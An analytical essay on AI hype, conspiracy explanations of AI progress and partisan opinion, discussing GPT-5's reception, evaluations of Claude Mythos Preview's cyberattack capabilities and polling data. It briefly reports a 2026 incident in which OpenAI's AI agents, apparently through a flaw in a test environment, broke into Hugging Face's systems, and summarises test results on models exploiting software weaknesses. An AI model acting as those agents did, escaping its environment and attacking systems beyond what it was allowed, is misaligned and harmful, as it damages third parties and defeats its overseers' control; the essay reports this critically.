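OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised expectations beforehand. He posted an image from the Star Wars film *Rogue One* that got almost six million views (Marcus, *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, 2025). Marcus later wrote in the New York Times that Altman had implied the model could amount to artificial general intelligence (*The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking*, 2025).

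GPT-5 disappointed many users. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport judged it slightly better than earlier models for some purposes and worse for others. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, an older model whose manner they preferred. OpenAI restored it, and Altman conceded that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*). Wilkins's article in the magazine Futurism, *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, reported that AI progress was slowing to a crawl.

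Within two days, David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". His post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced, argued against the prediction that one model would improve itself and leave all its rivals behind. Sacks pointed out that the leading models scored about the same and kept overtaking one another. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he said he was not denying the progress and allowed that the situation could change. Close competition is good evidence that no company had pulled far ahead of the others, but it does not show how fast they were all progressing.

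Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further, writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputed this in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, he wrote that officials in Washington were rapidly deciding that GPT-5 had failed and that AGI was no longer a worry. This was his impression rather than a survey finding, and he disagreed with those officials. But Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* also predicted that policymakers would come to believe AI progress was slowing, which would make preparing for more powerful AI seem less urgent.

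The measurements showed no such slowdown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. On METR's trend, that would have grown to about 143 minutes by August, when GPT-5 was released. GPT-5's time horizon was 214 minutes, and it remains above the trend even after METR's later correction. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rose somewhat more slowly than its trend. It gained about 8 points in the eight months between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, compared with the 10 expected at roughly 15 points a year.

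Many people saw a plateau, probably because the name "GPT-5" led them to expect a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But OpenAI had released several improved models in between, and people compared GPT-5 with those. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that OpenAI had designed it mainly to be easier to use. It chose automatically when to "think", so many people used a reasoning model for the first time. The two also found it strange that the launch had won them new readers, since their thesis never depended on AI capabilities ceasing to improve. They question how good someone's evidence was if one product could change that person's view of where AI is heading.

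Marcus was right that OpenAI had oversold GPT-5, but it was a mistake to infer from this that the field had stalled. Nine months later, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon more than four times as long as GPT-5's.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, describing it as a leap in the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. It called the model too dangerous to sell widely and gave access to selected technology companies through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software, with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Unlike GPT-5, which anyone could try, the model was available to almost nobody, so most people had to judge the seller's claims without using it.

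*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, urged governments to treat the Mythos model as a national security risk that required urgent action. In early May the Trump administration called in the heads of five technology companies and proposed mandatory vetting of models before release, similar to drug approval, according to *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, from CPPPE, a University of Maryland policy centre.

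Some commentators saw the claims about Mythos as marketing. In *Mythos or mirage*, written for Airbus's security consultancy, Jowers (2026) advised security teams to "look past the marketing". Others accepted that Mythos could find security weaknesses but questioned how much this mattered. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, reported an industry veteran's view that the real difficulty is fixing weaknesses rather than finding them.

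The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that sells no models, was well placed to evaluate Mythos Preview. It had early access and had run the same kinds of test since 2023, so it could compare the model with earlier systems on equal terms, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

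AISI cautioned that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, thought AISI's report backed up Anthropic's claims, while Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, wrote that the "jury is still out". But Willison was writing about the model's skill, and Quinn about the threat to real networks.

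Later results strengthened the case that the skill was real. Mythos Preview failed AISI's other simulation at first, but the stronger version given to Glasswing's partners completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model had completed it. AISI had estimated in February that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

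In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and assessed the two halves of Anthropic's claim separately. To measure how well models exploit known weaknesses, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Epoch AI explained that some sceptics who had argued the two models were equally good had relied on tests of the earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Several of the scores in the index came from the companies themselves, so it is less independent than AISI's tests.

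The evidence on finding weaknesses was much less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. This increase does not prove a leap in ability, because Glasswing had also paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE claimed that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic had showcased. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than those tools.

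Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities were not just hype. The evidence supports that conclusion for exploiting weaknesses, but Anthropic's claim about finding them remains unproven. Whether the model was an emergency depends mostly on how well real organisations defend themselves, which none of these tests measured.

### Who gains from a warning

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of the most capable models, and Altman agreed. Sacks, by then chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told them to slow down without waiting for the government and to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic" (quoted in The Tribune, *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*). He argued that companies face lawsuits if their products enable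 a damaging cyberattack, and that customers prefer predictable models. If the companies refused to slow down on their own, he said, it would show they were seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from competition, or trying to influence the election.

The conservative site Townhall covered this under the headline *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). Sacks also told CBS News that fear of AI was becoming "a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). His argument about motives was milder than that of President Trump, who called the safety concerns a "hoax" that week (The Independent, *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as 'hoax'*).

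Sacks is probably right that the motives are mixed. But his argument doesn't reduce the danger, because a company worries about liability for a cyberattack only if its product could help cause one. His proposed test of sincerity is also weak, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals and makes the public little safer. A sincere company might therefore refuse as readily as a cynical one. Sacks himself had praised the vigorous competition among five American developers a year earlier. His test would work better if all the leading companies could slow down together without losing much and still declined.

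A profit motive could explain why a chief executive asks for regulation, but it less easily explains why Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic that month to warn the public. It could also explain why some people dismiss such warnings, since investors and rival companies can lose money if governments restrict AI.

### Telling a real gain from a sales pitch

Motives are hard to observe, so it is usually more productive to ask what evidence would exist if a given claim were true. Narayanan points out in the slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology* that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he recommends uplift studies, which give a tool to some people and not to others and then compare their work. The table applies this approach to the most common claims in arguments about hype.

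| Claim | What does not settle it | Independent evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do something new | A company's demonstration, or its best result from many attempts | Tests on unpublished tasks by a body that does not sell the model |
| The model is ahead of the trend | A record score, or users' first impressions | The same tests on older models, under the same conditions, with a margin of error |
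| The model makes people more productive | Praise from selected customers | An uplift study that assigns access at random |
| AI is spreading quickly | The number of people who have access | Records of how often people use it, and for what |
| The model is dangerous | The company's decision to withhold it | Tests against realistic safeguards, such as a network with active defenders |
| A rule that a company wants would protect the public | The company's stated motives | Analysis by people with no stake of what the rule would prevent and which firms would bear the cost |

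GPT-5's critics cited users' impressions, but this test required them to compare the model with the trend. For Mythos Preview's ability to exploit weaknesses, Anthropic had good independent support for the first two rows but only partial support for the fifth.

Independent evidence can arrive quickly. AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview within a week of the announcement because it already had access to the model and years of comparable scores. When a company keeps a model to itself, as Anthropic did with the systems behind the acceleration that METR reported in November 2026, outsiders cannot test it until the company gives them access.

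## Explaining AI progress as a hoax or a plot

A conspiracy explanation attributes an event mainly to a secret agreement among powerful people. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, uses a similar definition and notes that such an explanation may be true. For example, the Watergate burglars did conspire with their employers.

Ordinary suspicion of AI companies is weaker than the belief that AI progress is a hoax or a plot. Most Americans have little or no trust in how businesses use AI, according to Gallup, but a person can distrust a company without believing its executives have secretly arranged anything. The argument that AI progress is hype doesn't need a conspiracy either, since each company has its own reasons to exaggerate.

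Reactions to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 show the difference. Two critics objected to how OpenAI told the story. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the break-in "primarily a public-relations story" in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, but accepted that language models were getting good at finding security weaknesses. The media researcher Johannes Klingebiel complained in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI was blaming the model for the company's own failed experiment.

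Others doubted the story itself. Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* that problems with it were emerging. Dir.bg's *OpenAI може нарочно да са преувеличили историята* ("OpenAI may have deliberately exaggerated the story") relayed two of the arguments to Bulgarian readers, that the American authorities should have intervened if the break-in was real and that a Pentagon contractor should have had better security. Neither argument is strong, because governments seldom intervene within a week and security experts had already pointed to a flaw in OpenAI's test environment.

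### Four forms

*The results are fake.* On this view, companies invent their scores or have hidden people do the work. A famous precedent is the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine first shown in Vienna in 1770, which later toured Europe and America with a human player hidden inside its cabinet.

*The companies stage incidents to win regulation.* In the Hugging Face case, the order of events counts against a joint stunt. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on a Thursday, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source the following Tuesday (Pearl, 2026, *Hugging Face Said Last Week It Was Attacked*). Hugging Face did not know the source when it published. OpenAI could still have staged the attack alone, but even a hostile account three months later, *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026), did not allege this. It accused journalists of uncritically accepting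 the industry's version and attributed the episode to OpenAI's failure to restrict its agents properly.

One theory is that the warnings are a plot by rivals or a foreign state to slow down a competitor or a whole country. President Trump used similar language when he posted about a "SICK conspiracy".

*The companies are hiding systems far stronger than those they show.* People who believe this overstate what AI can do, whereas the other three forms lead people to deny a capability or its danger. The belief has some basis, because companies do have models that the public cannot use. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased and unannounced, and Anthropic was using internal models that were not available to the public when METR studied the company. The conspiracy explanation adds the claims that the hidden models are far stronger than the public ones and that there is an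 agreement to conceal this.

The hoax and plot explanations also have different political effects. Voters who think the results are fake see nothing to regulate, while those who suspect a hidden superintelligence may want drastic rules but may also distrust any inspector who reports finding nothing.

### Why sudden events attract such explanations

People tend to expect a big event to have a big cause. In a study by the psychologists Leman and Cinnirella (2007), people who read about an attempt to assassinate a president suspected a conspiracy more when the president died than when he survived. This may be partly sound reasoning, as McCauley and Jacques argued in 1979, because a group of plotters may be more likely to succeed than a lone gunman. But that reasoning holds only if plotters really are better at producing the outcome. A flaw in a test environment can let AI agents out without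 anyone's help, and that cause seems too small for what OpenAI called an unprecedented incident.

Conspiracy theories are most compelling when the official account seems inadequate or an event has no definitive explanation, according to *Psychometric assessment of the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale*. In July OpenAI had published only preliminary findings, so its account was still incomplete.

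*American Conspiracy Theories* (2014), by the political scientists Uscinski and Parent, also links conspiracy theories to political loss. It draws on more than 100,000 letters that readers had sent to American newspapers since 1890. Letter writers mostly accused Republicans and big business of conspiring when the president was a Republican, and Democrats and the left when the president was a Democrat. Uscinski and Parent concluded that people out of power use these theories to explain their losses and rally their side. If so, the villains in theories about AI should change when a different party takes power.

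In the 2023 RAND commentary *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming*, the behavioural scientist Douglas Yeung predicted that AI would attract conspiracy theories, mainly because AI systems cannot explain their own outputs, which leaves room for people to invent explanations, and because they come from large companies and government agencies that many people already distrust. Yeung also expected foreign and corporate rivals to spread the theories and thought some violence likely.

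Later research supports the second reason better than the first. In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 Americans and found no correlation between how transparent people thought AI was and how strongly they believed conspiracy theories about it. Belief was also not significantly related to how intelligent they thought AI was. It was higher among those who thought AI could operate without human help and lower among those who thought its interests matched their own.

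Experiments then tested whether these perceptions cause the belief. In one, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, a fictional shopping assistant. Some read that it needed instructions from users and others that it did not. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they believed statements such as that governments or corporations used ShopWise to control society. Belief averaged 2.83 among those who read that it needed instructions and 3.74 among those who read that it did not. It was also higher among people who read that ShopWise served its developers (3.61) than among those who read that it served users (2.97). Zhao and colleagues found the same two effects with a fictional banking chatbot, and again in samples from the United States and China. These suspicions could well grow, since companies are now selling AI agents that work with little supervision. However, the statements that participants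 rated were about matters such as control and surveillance, not about whether AI progress was real.

### What surveys have measured

No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample whether companies fake AI progress or stage incidents. Sceptical posts online cannot show how common these beliefs are, because people who post are not typical of the public.

In *Dark Future*, Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025) developed a 30-item questionnaire on AI conspiracy beliefs with 788 Turkish volunteers, whose average age was 25. Its five themes include global control, disinformation and an arms race, but not faked results. One draft item was that AI systems will surpass human intelligence and become capable of ruling humans. Many AI safety researchers fear this, and it involves no secret agreement. Scores correlated more strongly with anxiety about losing jobs to AI (0.65) than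 with general belief in conspiracies (0.51), and people with postgraduate education scored higher than those who had finished only high school. The questionnaire may therefore measure worry about AI at least as much as belief in a plot.

More general surveys give a rough idea of how many people might be receptive to such explanations. In Verasight's *Do people believe hidden plots shape major events?* (2026), 30% of 1,000 American adults agreed that hidden plots produce many important events, 37% disagreed, and the rest did neither. Agreeing with such a broad statement doesn't mean that someone believes a particular theory about AI.

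Polls on AI suggest that the dismissive forms have not persuaded most Americans. In September 2026, 73% said they were concerned about a threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a Politico poll in which most people believed the AI leaders' warnings. Someone who considers the warnings a plot probably wouldn't answer this way, but someone who believes in a hidden superintelligence would, so these polls can't show how many people believe the fourth form.

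### How long a large secret lasts

Grimes, a physicist, proposed a way to estimate whether a conspiracy could stay secret. Suppose N people know the secret and each has a small probability p of exposing it in any given year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats φ as a constant rate of exposure, so the probability that the secret is out after t years is

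L(t) = 1 − e^(−φt)

He estimated p from three real scandals: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, the Tuskegee study that withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, and the FBI's flawed forensic science. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the scandal came out. To favour the conspirators, he counted everyone who might have known, including all 30,000 NSA employees. His estimates of p ranged from about 4 in a million to about 245 in a million.

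For a faked Moon landing, he assumed that 411,000 people, NASA's peak workforce, were keeping the secret, and he used his lowest estimate of the chance that any one of them would expose it in a given year. Under those assumptions, the probability of exposure would have passed 95% after 3.68 years.

The original paper had a mathematical error. When Grimes let the number of conspirators fall as they died, his curve for the probability of exposure rose and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. A correction followed, and his later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, adds up the risk over time, so the probability can never decrease. The Moon landing figure does not change, because it assumes a constant number of conspirators.

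The formula also makes large conspiracies look slightly too durable. It uses φ as the yearly rate of exposure, but φ is a probability and can never exceed 1, so even a conspiracy of a billion people would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. If the yearly rate were simply N × p, a faked Moon landing would reach 95% in about 1.8 years.

The choice of inputs matters far more. Grimes could study only conspiracies that had been exposed, so p may be too high for those that are still secret. He acknowledges this but thinks his generous head counts make up for it. N is just as uncertain, because most NASA employees would not have needed to know that the landing was fake. If only 500 people knew, the same formula gives about a 10% chance of exposure in 50 years. Grimes replies that in science, everyone who works with the data would have to be in on the deception or they would discover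 it. That is a good argument, but it relies on outsiders checking the work, which the formula leaves out.

The same is true of AI. Suppose that 5,000 people at rival laboratories have known since ChatGPT's release that the progress is fake. After four years, the formula gives an 8% chance of exposure with Grimes's lowest value of p and a 94% chance with his highest, so it cannot settle the question.

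Outside checks can rule out a hoax across the whole field. Millions of people use these systems every day and can set them new problems, and no hidden workforce could write that many replies within seconds. Anyone with suitable hardware can download some of the models and run them offline, where no human could be helping. Each company also has a strong commercial reason to expose a rival's fraud. The UK's AI Security Institute found large gains in its own tests. A company could still cheat on one benchmark or edit one demonstration, but fraud by one firm would not explain the whole field's progress.

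These checks don't work on a system that nobody outside the company can use. If 200 people at one company hid a much stronger model for two years, the formula gives a 0.2% to 9% chance of exposure. The belief in hidden systems is therefore the hardest of the four to refute, though there is no good evidence for the enormous gap it usually assumes between hidden and public systems.

### From belief to action

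In early 2020 a theory circulated that 5G mobile networks caused COVID-19 or helped it spread. That spring people in the United Kingdom abused telecoms engineers in the street and set fire to dozens of phone masts, some of which did not carry 5G. One of the masts served a temporary hospital in Birmingham.

Jolley and Paterson surveyed about 600 British adults for *Pylons ablaze* (2020). Those who believed more strongly in the conspiracy theory linking 5G to COVID-19 were angrier, and the angrier they were, the more they thought violence was justified. People were surveyed only once, so the results cannot show that the belief came first.

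The theory was easy to act on because it pointed to an unguarded physical object near people's homes and described an immediate danger to their families. Data centres fit part of that description, but not all four forms would motivate an attack. A person who thinks AI is fake has little reason to burn down a data centre, whereas someone who thinks the building contains a secret system that threatens humanity might feel obliged to. The dismissive forms are more likely to lead people to do nothing, which gives their representatives a reason to do nothing too.

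### Real secrets and changing minds

Companies and governments do hide things, as Grimes's three scandals show, and each discovery makes the next accusation easier to believe. OpenAI, for example, delayed telling Australia about the breach of a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A delay can have an innocent cause, such as an unfinished investigation, but people who learn of a breach late can reasonably wonder what else they have not heard.

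However, the delay is poor evidence that the incident was staged. A company that staged break-ins to advertise its models or win regulation would want to announce them quickly. Slow disclosure better fits a company embarrassed by the breach, and that possibility is a reason to require incident reports by a deadline.

*The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a 2023 review of 25 studies, explains that conspiracy theories are difficult to debunk because believers can treat the attempt as part of the cover-up. In December 2024, a group of flat-earthers travelled to Antarctica to see whether the summer sun stays up for 24 hours, which would contradict their theory. The sun stayed up, and some of them admitted it. Many believers at home decided that the footage was fake or that the travellers had been plants.

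Most of the interventions in the review had little or no effect. The most effective ones taught people to think critically or prompted them to think analytically, often before they heard the conspiracy theory. RAND recommended warning people when they encounter false claims and telling them where scientists agree. The second recommendation would be hard to apply to AI, because experts agree that the systems have improved but disagree about how dangerous they will become.

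Specific evidence can change the minds of people who already believe a conspiracy theory. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. A chatbot responded to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A chatbot may be less persuasive to someone who thinks its maker is part of the plot. That person might trust a test of AI's abilities more if they could choose the task and watch an independent group run it.

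## How party loyalty shapes what people accept

Most people will never test an AI system themselves, so they rely on others to judge whether a warning is serious. On political subjects, they often turn to the leaders of their own party. An elite cue is a signal from a trusted leader to followers about what to think on an issue. The party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to the same survey question. A wide gap on AI could delay a rule, because a party that holds Congress or the presidency can block a measure its voters don't want.

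When an issue is new, party leaders often have no settled position on it, so how people vote reveals little about their views on it. Then prominent politicians take opposite sides, perhaps because the proposed remedy would hurt one party's allies, and their followers hear about it. Eventually, accepting or rejecting a fact can become a way to show which party someone belongs to. A person who changes their mind at that stage risks annoying their friends, however good the evidence is.

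### How a cue becomes an opinion

The political scientist John Zaller set out the best-known model of this process in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people hold a loose collection of considerations, meaning reasons to favour one side or the other, rather than finished opinions. They use these to put together an answer when a pollster asks.

1. *Receive.* A person has to hear a message and understand it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages.
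2. *Accept.* People resist messages that conflict with their political values, but only if they know enough to see the conflict. A Republican may agree that experts should test AI systems before release, then change their mind on learning that Democrats are behind the proposal.
3. *Sample.* When someone asks for an opinion, the person averages the considerations that come to mind most easily, which are often the most recent. Their answer can therefore change from week to week without any deep change of view.

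The chance that a message persuades someone is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they then accept it. Paying more attention makes people more likely to receive a message, but less likely to accept it if it comes from the other party. The invented figures below illustrate how this could affect Republicans when a Democratic senator warns about AI.

| Attention to politics | Receives the warning | Accepts it if received | Persuaded |
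|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Medium | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

People who pay moderate attention to politics change their views the most, because they hear the warning but often don't notice which party it comes from. The model also predicts that people who follow politics closely will agree when party leaders agree, and will be the most divided when the leaders disagree. Zaller found this pattern in opinion on the Vietnam War. In the early years, when leaders of both parties backed the war, attentive liberals and conservatives both tended to support it. Attentive liberals turned against the war once prominent liberals did.

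### Loyalty or trust

Zaller's model leaves open why people accept their own side's messages. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, attributes this to motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to reach. One voter's belief about the climate has no effect on the climate but can affect whether their friends still trust them, so the voter has more to gain from agreeing with the group than from being right.

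In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan and colleagues asked 1,111 Americans to interpret a small table of results. Some were told the table showed whether a skin cream cured a rash, and others that it showed whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. Both versions used the same numbers, and the obvious reading was wrong because the right answer required comparing proportions. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream version, but on the handgun version they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. As a result, the most numerate liberals and conservatives were also the furthest apart, which suggests that party differences don't come only from a lack of skill.

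Critics think people who simply want to be right could produce much the same results. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2019) argues that people may differ because they find different sources credible. Suppose two voters each think there is a 50% chance that an AI system is dangerous, and a scientist then warns that it is. One voter thinks the scientist is four times as likely to give this warning if the system is dangerous as if it is not, and so uses Bayes' rule to raise the estimate to 80%. The other thinks the scientist would give the warning either way and stays at 50%. Both have reasoned correctly from what they believe about the scientist, although one of those beliefs may be badly mistaken.

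The two accounts imply different remedies. If people follow their party because they trust its sources, a warning from a source they already trust should persuade them. If they do it to keep their place in a group, they also need a way to change their minds without seeming disloyal. People probably have both motives, and experiments like Kahan's can't easily separate them because members of different parties differ in both their prior beliefs and what they want to believe.

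Some of the gap between parties in survey answers may reflect loyalty rather than belief. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock and colleagues offered some participants small payments for correct answers to factual questions, and the gap shrank by more than half. Without the payments, some people had apparently used their answers to support their party.

This is a reason to be cautious about startling polls. York (2026), in *A Democratic fantasy world*, reported a NewsGuard/YouGov survey in which 42% of Democrats and 7% of Republicans said the 2024 shooting of Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, was staged. York, a conservative columnist, took the answers as sincere, but some may instead express dislike of Trump. Either way, Democrats, too, judge events by party, and a claim that spreads on social media can divide the parties, as a leader's statement can.

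### Experiments with leaders' cues

To isolate the effect of a cue, researchers need to vary what a leader says while keeping everything else the same. This was unusually easy with Trump, who had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same subjects at different times. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope asked Americans about policies such as raising the minimum wage. They truthfully told some participants that Trump had supported the liberal position and others that he had supported the conservative one, and did not mention him to the rest.

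Many Republicans moved towards whichever position the researchers attributed to Trump, even when it was the liberal one. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people with little political knowledge and self-described conservatives followed him most readily. People with firm conservative principles should have resisted the liberal position, so many self-described conservatives seem to have used the label to express loyalty more than support for a set of policies.

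Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested whether arguments persuade people less when their party's leader disagrees. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) reports their experiment with 4,531 Americans, 24 policy issues and 48 short messages containing arguments and evidence. Some participants read a message, some learned that their party's leader (Trump or Joe Biden) took the opposite view, and some got both. Learning the leader's view often moved people more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked about as well on people who knew their leader disagreed as on people who didn't.

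The two effects therefore roughly add up. Suppose an argument raises support for a rule by 4 points and the leader's opposition lowers it by 6. Among people exposed to both, support falls by 2 points. A pollster might conclude that the argument failed, but without it support would have fallen by 6. A president who dismisses a danger can thus reduce his followers' support for action and still leave them open to evidence. Conditions outside the experiment are less favourable to the argument, because a loyal Republican may never come across it, whereas everyone in the experiment was shown it.

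### Climate change and COVID-19

The American public took more than a decade to divide by party over climate change. In June 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. That summer George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". In the late 1990s, Gallup still found that roughly half of both Republicans and Democrats thought the effects of warming had already started.

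In *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views of Global Warming* (2011), McCright and Dunlap tracked whether Americans thought the effects of global warming had begun. In 2001, about 60% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans said they had. By 2010, the figures were about 70% and 29%, so the gap had grown from about 11 points to about 41. Most of the change came from Republicans, who became less convinced while the scientific evidence grew stronger.

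*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021), a study of decades of news coverage and polls, found that Democratic politicians featured in climate stories more often than Republican ones, and that their messages tended to come before rises in Republican scepticism. Republican voters may have learned what to think partly by seeing who was on the other side, not just by listening to their own leaders. If so, a politician who campaigns on an issue can harden the opposition to it.

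An early post on the forum LessWrong, *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, treated the climate debate as a warning for people worried about AI. The post blamed the division over climate on motivated reasoning combined with social rewards for agreeing with one's group, though it acknowledged that the causes were unclear. Opinions about AI risk were then weak and didn't follow party lines, so the post urged advocates, before opinions hardened, to speak respectfully and avoid overstating their certainty.

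COVID-19 divided the parties within weeks. On 28 February 2020, Trump told a rally that the Democrats' criticism of his response was "their new hoax", and he later said he meant the criticism, not the virus. In mid-March, less than two months after the first confirmed American case, Pew Research Center found that 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans saw the outbreak as a major threat to the population's health. By July the figures were 85% and 46%. The gap widened from 26 points to 39, but Republicans also became more worried, which fits Tappin and colleagues' finding that evidence still persuades people whose leader plays it down.

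The early outbreaks were worst in places that vote Democratic, so local danger explains some of the gap. Evidence from Canada suggests that leaders mattered too. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (Merkley et al., 2020) found no members of Parliament playing down the virus that spring, and similar levels of social distancing among supporters of different parties.

### How opinion on AI changed sides

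Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of each party that was more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (Democrats minus Republicans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
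| 2024 | 46% | 55% | −9 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | +7 |

The gap on AI moved by 16 points in two years, or 8 points a year. The climate gap grew by about 3 points a year between 2001 and 2010, and the COVID-19 gap reached 26 points in about eight weeks. The surveys asked different things, so the comparison is rough, but opinion seems to have shifted faster on AI than on the climate and far more slowly than on the virus.

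In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans placed AI's risk to society in the top two of five categories. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), who reported the results in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, described AI as a relatively nonpartisan issue. Their report came out in June 2026, but they had done the fieldwork in October 2025, and by June Pew's respondents had already begun to divide by party.

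The timing suggests that people's concern about AI depends partly on which party holds the White House. Republicans worried more about AI under Biden, and Democrats worry more under Trump, who has embraced the industry. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it has hardly changed among moderates in either party. Zaller's model would predict this if the most liberal and most conservative people pay the most attention to politics.

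But leaders' cues don't explain the whole change. Pew Research Center found that the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce employment rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the share of Republicans went from 70% to 68%. If Trump's enthusiasm had reassured Republicans about their jobs, the Republican share should have fallen much further. Younger people lean Democratic and have more reason to fear for entry-level work, which could explain part of the Democratic rise.

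Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their views of AI companies. In the annual corporate reputation ranking by Axios and the Harris Poll, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and the gap had grown to 12 points by May 2026. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, although the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute may have kept Anthropic from gaining as much Republican goodwill as other AI companies, or helped it gain Democratic goodwill while they lost it, but the ranking can't show which.

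Data centres are the clearest case of Republican voters not following Trump, who strongly supports building them. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of largely the same people, in February and March 2026 and in June and July. Between them, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. Politicians' cues should matter more on whether an AI system might escape human control, because people can't easily judge that for themselves, as they can a building site near their home.

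### Trump's "hoax" posts

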